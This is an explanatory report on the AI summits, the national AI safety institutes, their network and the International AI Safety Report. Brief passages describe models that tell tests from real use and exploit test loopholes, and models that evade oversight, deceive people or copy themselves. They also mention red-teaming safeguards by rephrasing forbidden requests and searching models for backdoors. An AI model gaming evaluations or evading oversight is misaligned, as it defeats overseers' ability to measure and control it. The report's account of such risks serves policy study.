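# International AI safety summits, institutes and scientific networks: what they have and have not achieved

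## What are the summits, institutes and networks, and how did they begin?

The AI summits are a series of international meetings at which governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks and benefits of advanced artificial intelligence. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since, and Switzerland plans to host the fifth in June 2027. Over the same years, several governments set up technical bodies to test AI systems, and ten of them formed a network. An international team of researchers began writing a regular report on the scientific evidence on the risks of AI, and scientists from China and the West held their own dialogues.

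The summits, institutes and networks have produced many documents, but it is much harder to establish whether any company or government has acted differently because of them.

### Frontier AI, evaluations and safeguards

The first summit focused on "frontier" AI. In the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union described this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A general-purpose model can write code, translate a contract and answer a question about chemistry, while a "narrow" AI, such as a chess program, does one thing. Because the definition moves with the technology, a model at the frontier in 2023 is no longer there. Only a few companies make frontier models at any one time.

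The hosts also limited the risks under discussion. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public and participants, focuses on misuse, where someone uses a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where an advanced system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. It leaves bias, misinformation and job automation to national governments and existing international efforts. These efforts included the work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that had adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019, and the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started as chair of the G7 earlier in 2023.

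An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might test an ability by having the model try to break into a copy of a poorly defended computer network and recording how far it gets. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from being misused or from acting outside its limits, such as training it to refuse certain requests or adding a filter that screens its answers. Evaluators test a safeguard by attacking it. For example, they rephrase a forbidden request until the model complies, and record how much work that took. When outsiders run any of these tests before the company releases the model, it is called pre-deployment testing.

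Success in such a test is easier to interpret than failure, because a model that fails to break into the network may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have given it poor instructions and too few tools. Evaluators must get a model to show its full ability, a step they call elicitation, or they will underestimate it. The British institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), already warned that evaluations may not reveal the full limits of a model's capabilities. The problem has since grown. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models that more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

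### Why governments wanted knowledge of their own

The release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 took governments by surprise. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, called it "a Sputnik moment for humanity". A week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak (2023) explained the British response in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the companies developing it. These companies, he argued, did not always understand what their models might become able to do, and had an incentive to build the best model fastest. He concluded that governments should not leave them "marking their own homework", especially on national security, which he thought only a state could properly assess.

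In its founding paper, the UK government pointed to practical problems. Companies followed no common standard of quality in their safety research, and outsiders could not verify their test results. Some evaluations also required very sensitive knowledge, such as how to design a weapon, that a private company does not hold.

Sunak also used the same argument against rushing to regulate. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and concluded that Britain should build expertise first. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Better evidence reduces both risks. But "understand first" is also a convenient position for a government that does not want to regulate, and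 in 2023 the British government argued for testing and against early legislation in the same speech.

UK ministers announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and later turned it into the AI Safety Institute (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). They gave it about £100 million.

### The five strands

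The summits are more visible than the institutes and networks. They bring ministers and heads of government together with company executives and researchers, and they produce declarations and voluntary promises that are not legally binding. Each host sets the agenda, and both the agenda and the guest list have grown. The British organisers planned for around 100 participants. According to *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, the French government invited about 90 countries and nearly 1,000 people to the Paris summit in February 2025. The Paris agenda had five themes, one of which included safety.

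An AI safety institute is a government body, or an office with a government mandate, that studies and tests advanced AI. Araujo and colleagues found that the earliest three, in the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, were all technical government bodies that focused on the safety of advanced systems and had no power to regulate. The British institute does not certify systems as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. The EU AI Office represents the EU among the institutes and does much of the same work, including evaluating models, but it also enforces law. The British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

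The International Network of AI Safety Institutes links ten of these bodies so that they can compare methods and test models together. Its mission statement lists members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). China attended the Bletchley summit but is not among them. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name, and the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

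The International AI Safety Report is a survey of existing research for policymakers. Sunak proposed it on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that summarises climate science. The countries at Bletchley agreed to it, and the British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers control the content and do not recommend policies.

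Scientists also hold their own dialogues, which are the furthest removed from government. The best known is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a track-two dialogue, meaning that participants come from different countries and do not speak for their governments. Its founding members include Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens the series to the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Like others before it, the fifth meeting ended with a joint statement. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes it as a call on states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat. Researchers have also drawn up shared research agendas,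 most recently *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute.

### Timeline

The United Nations now has a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session brought all 193 member states to Geneva in the summer of 2026, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports. At about the same time, the Network completed its first guide to good testing practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Geneva will host the next summit in 2027, and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the dates. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) names the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028.

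| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | First summit, at Bletchley Park. The UK and the US announce their institutes that month. | UK government; Araujo and colleagues |
| February 2024 | Japan establishes its institute. | Araujo and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Second summit, in Seoul. Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and an interim version of the scientific report appears. | Dennis and colleagues |
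| 21 November 2024 | Ten institutes and offices launch the Network in San Francisco. | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
| January 2025 | The first full International AI Safety Report appears. | Bengio and colleagues |
| February 2025 | Third summit, in Paris. | Bengio and colleagues |
| Early December 2025 | The Network meets in San Diego and takes its present name. | UK government |
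| February 2026 | The second report appears. Fourth summit, in New Delhi. | Bengio and colleagues; Swissinfo |
| Summer 2026 | The Network meets in Seoul and completes its first best-practice guide. The UN Global Dialogue holds its first session. | UK AISI; Brookings |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Fifth summit, planned for Geneva. | Swiss Federal Office of Communications |

### Output, uptake and effect

Almost everything on this list of dates is a meeting, a new body or a publication. The work has been productive in that sense, but judging what it achieved is easier if we separate three levels. Output means that somebody produced something, such as a declaration, a test result or a guideline. Uptake means that other people used it. Effect means that it changed a decision, such as whether to delay a model, add a safeguard or pass a law.

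In a hypothetical case, the Network publishes a guideline on testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, which counts as output. The guideline recommends giving the model ten attempts at each task instead of one and letting it use a code editor. Uptake occurs when a company, Northgate, rewrites its test procedure to match and cites the guideline in its next safety report. Northgate's latest model completes 35% of the tasks under the new procedure, compared with 20% under the old one. Northgate's own policy requires stronger safeguards at 50%, so the company releases the model on the planned day with the planned safeguards. The guideline improved Northgate's measurement but did not change the release.

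If the model had scored 55% and Northgate had held it back for a month to build a better filter, the guideline would have reached the third level. So whether good work has an effect depends partly on luck, and a test that changes no decision may still have been worth running, just as a medical scan can be worth having when it finds nothing. Effects can also be bad, since a poorly designed test could delay a harmless model or reassure people about a dangerous one. The levels measure only influence, so somebody still has to judge whether that influence was good.

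The French institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to decide first which decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. This matters even more for institutes without regulatory powers, because they cannot block a release themselves and can affect one only by informing someone else's decision.

### Would it have happened anyway?

To say that a summit, test or report had an effect is to make a counterfactual claim about what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. If Northgate's engineers had already planned to move to ten attempts per task, the guideline changed nothing, even though the company cited it.

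People close to the summits have tended to judge them generously. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) attributes the Bletchley Declaration, the companies' Seoul commitments and the scientific report to the summits' format, regular schedule and ability to secure concrete commitments. The last reason is nearly circular, because the commitments are among the things it is supposed to explain. The format may well have mattered, and it is hard to imagine the Bletchley Declaration without a summit. It is less clear that the company commitments needed one. Bengio, who chairs the scientific report, co-wrote the paper. Insiders like him know the most about how the agreements came about, but they also have a stake in how the summits are judged.

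It is difficult to tell what effect the summits, the institutes and the companies' promises have each had, because there are few cases to study. There have been four summits, the Network has ten institutes, and perhaps a dozen companies matter. Many of the same companies sign the promises, send their executives to the meetings and open their models to the institutes, so there is no good comparison group.

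Much of the testing is also confidential, often for good reason. A piece by the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible, but recommends that evaluators withhold details of biological or cyber test material and of successful attacks on safeguards, because publishing them could help an attacker or spoil the test for later use. An institute may therefore find a serious flaw, and a company may fix it, without the public knowing.

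The main difficulty is that companies had their own reasons to act. In his speech before the first summit, Sunak said that AI companies had already given the United Kingdom privileged access to their models, and that many of the largest developers were warning about the risks. A company may also test its models to protect its reputation, reassure customers or head off stricter laws. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Testing changed those companies' decisions, but companies run such tests themselves, so this alone does not show whether any government institute made a difference.

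Some evidence can still help answer the question. A company's general thanks to an institute for its cooperation is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if the company names a specific flaw the institute found and the specific fix that followed, and stronger still if the company's own testers had looked for that flaw and missed it. The order of events can also help, mostly by ruling out causes, since a practice that a company adopted before a summit cannot have come from the promises it made there.

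## What did the four summits agree, and how did their purpose change?

Governments published at least one joint text at each summit, and these texts show how the series changed. In November 2023, 28 countries warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. By late February 2026, 89 countries had endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "harm".

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

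The British hosts wanted governments to reach a first shared understanding of the dangers of frontier AI. In the declaration published by the UK government, the participants said the most significant capabilities of these models could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They thought misuse and loss of control were hard to predict, partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

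The practical promises were modest. Governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies at home, accepting that their approaches might differ. They said developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to manage dangerous capabilities. They also backed an international research network on frontier AI safety and agreed to meet again in 2024. No government promised to pass a particular law, require a test or limit a model.

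The Bletchley Declaration lists as its parties those represented at the summit, so it records no refusals. They include the United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration's main subject was frontier risk, but it also covered many of the themes that later hosts promoted, including bias, privacy, the digital divide and help for developing countries.

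Preparing for the meeting may have achieved more than the agreed wording did. The UK government told Parliament that it had used the preceding months to encourage frontier AI companies to publish their safety policies. A summit gives officials a deadline for such requests, and the public can see if a company arrives with nothing.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit, which was smaller than the first and had three goals: safety, innovation and inclusivity. Leaders met online on 21 May. Ministers met the next day, with 19 countries represented, according to the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*. The ministers' statement had 27 signatory countries, so some apparently signed without attending that session.

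The leaders and the ministers produced very different texts, both of which appear in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders' declaration is general and mentions a "broad range of risks" without describing any. Its eleven signatories are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The ministers, joined by the EU, signed the summit series' most detailed statement on severe risk.

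The ministers' statement described two kinds of dangerous capability. A model might give meaningful help to non-state groups trying to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. It might also escape human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers accepted that governments should promote credible outside evaluations of such models. They also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which a risk would become severe if nobody took countermeasures, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Agreed thresholds would have let evaluators report whether a model had crossed a line that governments had set in advance.

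China signed neither text. The ministers' list omits Brazil, China and Ireland, which were on the Bletchley list, and adds Mexico and New Zealand. The list does not explain the absences. The leaders also attached a statement of intent to develop an international network on the science of AI safety, and the Network started work six months later. Companies made their Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the same summit.

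*The AI Seoul Summit*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, saw some merit in the complaint that the new topics had diluted what made the first summit unusual, but still considered Seoul important. The ministers' statement supports that view, since governments wrote more precisely about severe risk at the same meeting where they widened the agenda.

### Paris, February 2025

The French government wanted the AI Action Summit to be a different kind of meeting. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers promised to demystify AI and to move "from science fiction to reality". They planned to show 50 public-interest projects and had involved more than 700 people and organisations in five working groups. Participants came from over 100 countries.

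The joint statement, in the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), does not contain the words "frontier", "severe" or "catastrophic". Governments repeated that AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but gave safety only one short paragraph of its own. In it they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity, meaning the reliability of what people read and see. They described nothing else in the statement as a risk, and did not mention the thresholds that ministers had hoped to settle by then.

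The signatories were more specific than their predecessors on other subjects. They announced a platform to support public interest AI, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel.

Published counts of the signatories differ. The Canadian version lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* lists 61 countries and the same two bodies, while HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories in all. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists 73 entries, but it repeats Estonia, omits Cambodia, and includes organisations such as UNESCO, the OECD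 and the software company Hugging Face. Some of the difference therefore comes from whether the count includes organisations, and late additions may account for the rest. China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, nor did four other countries from the Bletchley list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

The absence of Britain and the United States from the signatories drew the most attention, because Britain had founded the series and the United States is home to most of the leading AI companies. Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately explain its decision. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, told reporters that Britain would only sign initiatives in its national interest. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and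 did not deal sufficiently with national security.

The United States came closest to giving a reason in Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. But he was describing American policy in general, not commenting on the wording of the statement. If the speech does reflect the American reason, the two governments had nearly opposite objections, since Britain wanted the statement to say more about hard security questions and the United States wanted less in it that might lead to regulation.

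### New Delhi, February 2026

India was the first host from the Global South, and it made spreading AI's benefits the summit's purpose. The summit was also the largest so far, with about 118 countries taking part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). The organisers divided the agenda into seven pillars, called "chakras". The Indian government described the result as a broad consensus on using AI for economic growth and social good, in an official release quoted in The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

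Six of the New Delhi declaration's seven pillars concern access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. The other, "Secure and Trusted AI", is the closest to the subject of the Bletchley summit. Under that pillar, governments agreed that it remains important to understand the "potential security aspects" of AI (Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). They recognised the value of voluntary industry-led measures, technical solutions and policies that enable innovation, but did not describe any danger that these measures should prevent.

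The commitments are also very light. The text, which appeared a day later than expected, uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Six times the governments "take note of" an initiative, such as a charter on access to AI or a playbook on training workers. In diplomatic language, that means acknowledging a document without endorsing it. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as bringing a lot of investment but few binding commitments.

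The final signatories of the New Delhi Declaration were 89 countries and two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Published counts differ partly because Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the first announcement. The government initially announced 88 signatories, which Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and the two organisations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported the new total of 91 on 24 February. The embassy's list of 87 countries includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it probably dates from between the two announcements. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives "89 countries and the EU", which also fits the final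 figure.

The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia endorsed this declaration. About 30 participating countries are not on the list of endorsers, and the list does not show whether they refused or did not respond. Nigeria and Türkiye are the only Bletchley signatories missing from it.

In Paris, governments had written about human rights, gender equality and international governance, and had committed themselves to new UN processes. The New Delhi declaration mentions none of these and includes respect for national sovereignty and national laws, which may be why the United States could accept it. This is an inference from the wording, not a reason Washington gave. The wording explains the British signature less well. The New Delhi declaration is no clearer on global governance than the Paris statement and says very little about national security, so by its own earlier standard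 Britain had grounds to refuse again. It may have judged that a second refusal, this time to India, would do it more harm than signing a text that required nothing.

### Was safety crowded out, or did the forum have to widen?

| Text | Signatories | US, UK and China | Wording on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | All three signed | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
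| Seoul, leaders, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | US and UK signed | None |
| Seoul, ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | US and UK signed | "Severe risks" from help with weapons and from models that evade oversight |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 to 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | China signed | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | All three signed | None |

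Critics of the change can argue that the summits lost what set them apart, which was their focus on the most capable systems. The G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN all discuss AI, but in January 2025 Velasco and colleagues could find no other forum devoted to those systems. They warned that a wider agenda would bring in many more technology companies and draw the summits into other disputes, such as how to regulate social media. Leaders and ministers also meet for only a day or two, so discussing skills and energy leaves them less time to decide what to do about a model that could help someone build a weapon.

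The main argument for widening the summits' agenda is that frontier AI affects people everywhere, but only a handful of countries make it. The ten countries whose leaders signed in Seoul are all wealthy. A government with no frontier developer of its own has little reason to attend a meeting about other countries' models, and may see rules written there as imposed on it. It is more likely to want computing power, trained workers and systems that work in its languages. Velasco and colleagues, who want to keep the focus on advanced AI, accept that countries from the Global South should help shape the outcomes. Some supporters of the new direction see no loss in it. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the New Delhi summit as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

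The disagreement is over whether a wider membership required governments to drop severe risks from the agenda. The early summits suggest that it did not, since India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda signed both the warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley and the detailed ministers' statement in Seoul. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 cannot explain the broader agenda in Paris either. Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who led the summit's working group on governance, reported in their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group had met for seven months, so the French plans were well under way by the autumn of 2024.

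The need for legitimacy therefore explains why hosts added new subjects, but not why they removed severe risks. A warning is harder to agree among 89 governments than among 28, and a host who wants many signatures will cut anything that might stop a government from signing. Work on severe risks also continued in the institutes, the Network and the scientific report, but those bodies can only supply evidence. The people who could act on that evidence attended the summits, and in Paris and New Delhi they agreed no text that asked them to do so.

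### A series without a charter

The summits have no governing treaty or charter, and no permanent secretariat, membership or budget. The host decides whom to invite, what to discuss and what text to propose, and its officials do most of the organising. Hosts have volunteered case by case, without a fixed rotation or a vote.

This looseness has had advantages. Velasco and colleagues think it won the support of heads of government, because each could shape a summit to suit national priorities and take credit for the result. Negotiators could then use the prestige of that support to get promises from companies and other governments. A regular series also creates deadlines. In Seoul, for example, companies agreed to present their risk management frameworks by the Paris summit.

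Nobody is responsible for checking what happens to a summit promise after a new host takes over. The clearest case is the task on thresholds that ministers set themselves in Seoul, with a rough date. Under a new host, the subject dropped out of the joint text without explanation. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the earlier summits. The Paris statement mentions follow-up at other events, such as a summit in Kigali and the World AI Conference, but not at the next summit in the series. After New Delhi, the non-profit Partnership on AI announced in *Building Momentum* that it would track past and future summit commitments. It can publish its findings but has no power to make governments respond to them.

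Observers can confuse what governments promised at the summits with what companies promised. Partnership on AI says the New Delhi declaration stresses transparency, data on real-world use and multilingual models, but none of these is in the governments' text. It probably had in mind the separate voluntary commitments that companies made at the same summit.

Civil society groups complain that governments consult them and then negotiate without them. In Paris, Singh and Verdier's working group brought together 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations, so civil society outnumbered the companies but had about a third as many members as the states. Groups with small budgets also struggle to pay for travel and to work in a foreign language. Because the summits have no permanent host, these groups have no single public record of discussions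 and decisions to consult. Proposals to help them include live translation, online tools for working groups and a shared archive. Partnership on AI wants continuous engagement with the communities that AI affects, not just another high-level statement.

### Proposals for reform

In a January 2025 memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, Velasco and colleagues sought to keep the benefits of a flexible series while improving continuity between summits. They mainly suggested dividing participation into two tracks. Track 1 would deal only with the governance of advanced AI. Its members would be countries with strong AI industries, expertise or regulation, along with the leading companies, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover how AI can serve the public interest. Governments would concentrate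 their political declarations on Track 1, and the host would control the agenda of Track 2.

The other proposals are meant to give the series some continuity:

- **Secretariat:** A small core team would stay on from one summit to the next and work alongside the host's own staff. It could grow later if the series needed it.
- **Agenda:** The previous, current and next hosts would form a "troika" and work from a plan covering several years.
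- **Hosting:** Track 1 countries would bid to host, the role would rotate between regions, and members would choose the winner two years ahead.
- **Interim meetings:** Ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to review new evidence and check progress on earlier promises.

The two-track idea answers the dispute over scope fairly well, because nobody has to choose between frontier risk and development. Its weak point is the choice of members. The memo's provisional list for Track 1 has 15 countries and the EU. It includes China, which is not in the existing Network, but no African country, not even Kenya, which is. Countries in Track 2 might reasonably conclude that they had been offered an exhibition and left out of the negotiation. The memo's preference for neutral venues also conflicts with its rule that only Track 1 countries may host, since Switzerland, the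 next host, is not on the list.

Two of the memo's roughly 30 co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would gain a regular place in Track 1. Organisers of earlier summits also contributed at a workshop. The memo states that not every author agrees with every recommendation.

Velasco and colleagues revisited the subject in July 2026, after two more summits. They found that the series had grown in scale and participation but still relied on informal structures, agendas driven by the host and an ad hoc secretariat, which they thought limited its long-term influence on policy. They again argued for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and separate technical meetings. Governments had moved in this direction in one respect, by announcing hosts as far ahead as 2028.

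Their diagnosis is plausible, but the two summits with the strongest texts on severe risk, Bletchley and Seoul, had no more formal structure than the two that followed. A British government that cared about the subject hosted Bletchley and co-hosted Seoul. A secretariat could have reminded the French organisers about the thresholds, but it could not have made them interested. The 2025 memo makes much the same point, treating sustained political will as a bigger problem than the choice of structure. Interim technical meetings might therefore be the most useful of the reforms, as they could continue under a host with other priorities.

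### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications says the two priorities are to use AI to drive prosperity and progress for all, and to foster its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The government has left this framework open so that it can respond to new developments. The host's aims again include safety, though here this refers to the use of AI, and the published plans do not mention severe risks or frontier models.

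The government has appointed the physicist Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. She will help shape the summit's scientific and strategic direction and bring in senior participants. From 2016 to 2025 she ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Many governments have funded and run CERN together for decades, so she has experience of the kind of continuity the summits lack.

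Swiss officials also began consulting early. On 1 April 2026, two ambassadors from the federal administration helped moderate a roundtable with people from government, universities, industry and civil society. ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), prepared for a meeting in Bern later that month, collects the roundtable's findings and written input from the wider community. A series of events called "Road to Geneva", open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society groups, will continue these consultations in the months before the summit. Partnership on AI has arranged regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts.

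## What are the national institutes allowed and equipped to do?

Of the Network's ten members, only the EU AI Office can demand information from the makers of frontier models and fine those that refuse. The others depend on companies to cooperate. The members also differ widely in size. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, while Australia and Kenya had no institute when they joined in November 2024.

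The British and American figures in the table date from 2026. Most of the other budget figures come from Araujo and colleagues, who found in October 2024 that the funding of the Japanese and French bodies was unclear. Some amounts are annual budgets and others are one-off sums, so they give only a rough idea of relative size.

| Member | Founded | Parent body | Legal basis | Latest budget and staff | Main task |
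|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Government decision; no statute | About £66 million a year, with another £120 million promised in October 2026; over 100 technical staff | Testing models and safeguards, research |
| United States | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology, Commerce Department | No statute; a bill would create one | About $15 million in 2026, including a loan; less than a third of the UK institute's staff | Voluntary testing, standards, assessing foreign models |
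| European Union | Early 2024 | European Commission | AI Act | €46.5 million to set it up | Enforcing rules for general-purpose models, evaluation |
| Japan | February 2024 | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | No regulatory powers | Unclear in 2024 | Evaluation methods, standards |
| Singapore | May 2024, in an existing research centre | Digital Trust Centre | Government designation | $37 million to set up the centre in 2022; later funding unclear | Research |
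| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | AI Basic Act, since January 2026 | – | Research, evaluation |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision | C$50 million, announced in April 2024 | Funding research, evaluation |
| France | January 2025 | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Government decision; no new legal body | Unclear in 2024 | Coordinating existing state laboratories |
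| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision | – | Advice to government, testing |
| Kenya | No institute when it joined | – | – | – | Representing Kenya in the Network |

### The United Kingdom and the United States

Britain has spent far more on testing than the United States. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) reported in July that the UK institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, the institute received £240 million in 2025, enough for three to four years at its current annual budget. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an additional £120 million. The tech trade association techUK had asked for more money for the institute,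 according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026).

The AI Security Institute's place in government is less clear than its funding. The institute describes itself on its own website as a directorate of DSIT, but its page on the government's main website places it in the Cabinet Office.

The British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. It has more influence inside government, partly because of its staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

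Ministers have given some related tasks to other bodies. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) go rogue. The UK institute therefore remains mainly a research and testing body, even as the government spends more on AI security.

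CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Under its current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI is industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. It negotiates voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks. The evaluations should focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. CAISI also helps industry write voluntary standards, compares American systems with those of rival countries, and searches foreign systems for backdoors, which are hidden ways to control them.

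The last item in CAISI's mandate, which is unusual for a safety body, requires it to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its staff may therefore have to oppose rules that the EU AI Office, a fellow Network member, enforces.

CAISI has little money for so many tasks. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer counts about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. This explains why two published comparisons with the UK institute differ. Transformer puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's $10 million at about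 one-eighth of the British budget. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

CAISI has also lost leaders and some of its freedom to publish. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and by November the head of NIST was also running CAISI. Transformer reported that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. ABC News then reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that officials might soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring it more attention and money.

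CAISI has skilled staff but little say in decisions. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. Transformer nevertheless found that the decision came mainly from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, so CAISI's testing apparently had little influence.

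### The EU AI Office and the smaller members

The EU AI Office gets its powers from a law, the AI Act, which covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is headquartered. The office can request documents and information from a provider. If these do not settle whether the provider is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a problem, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

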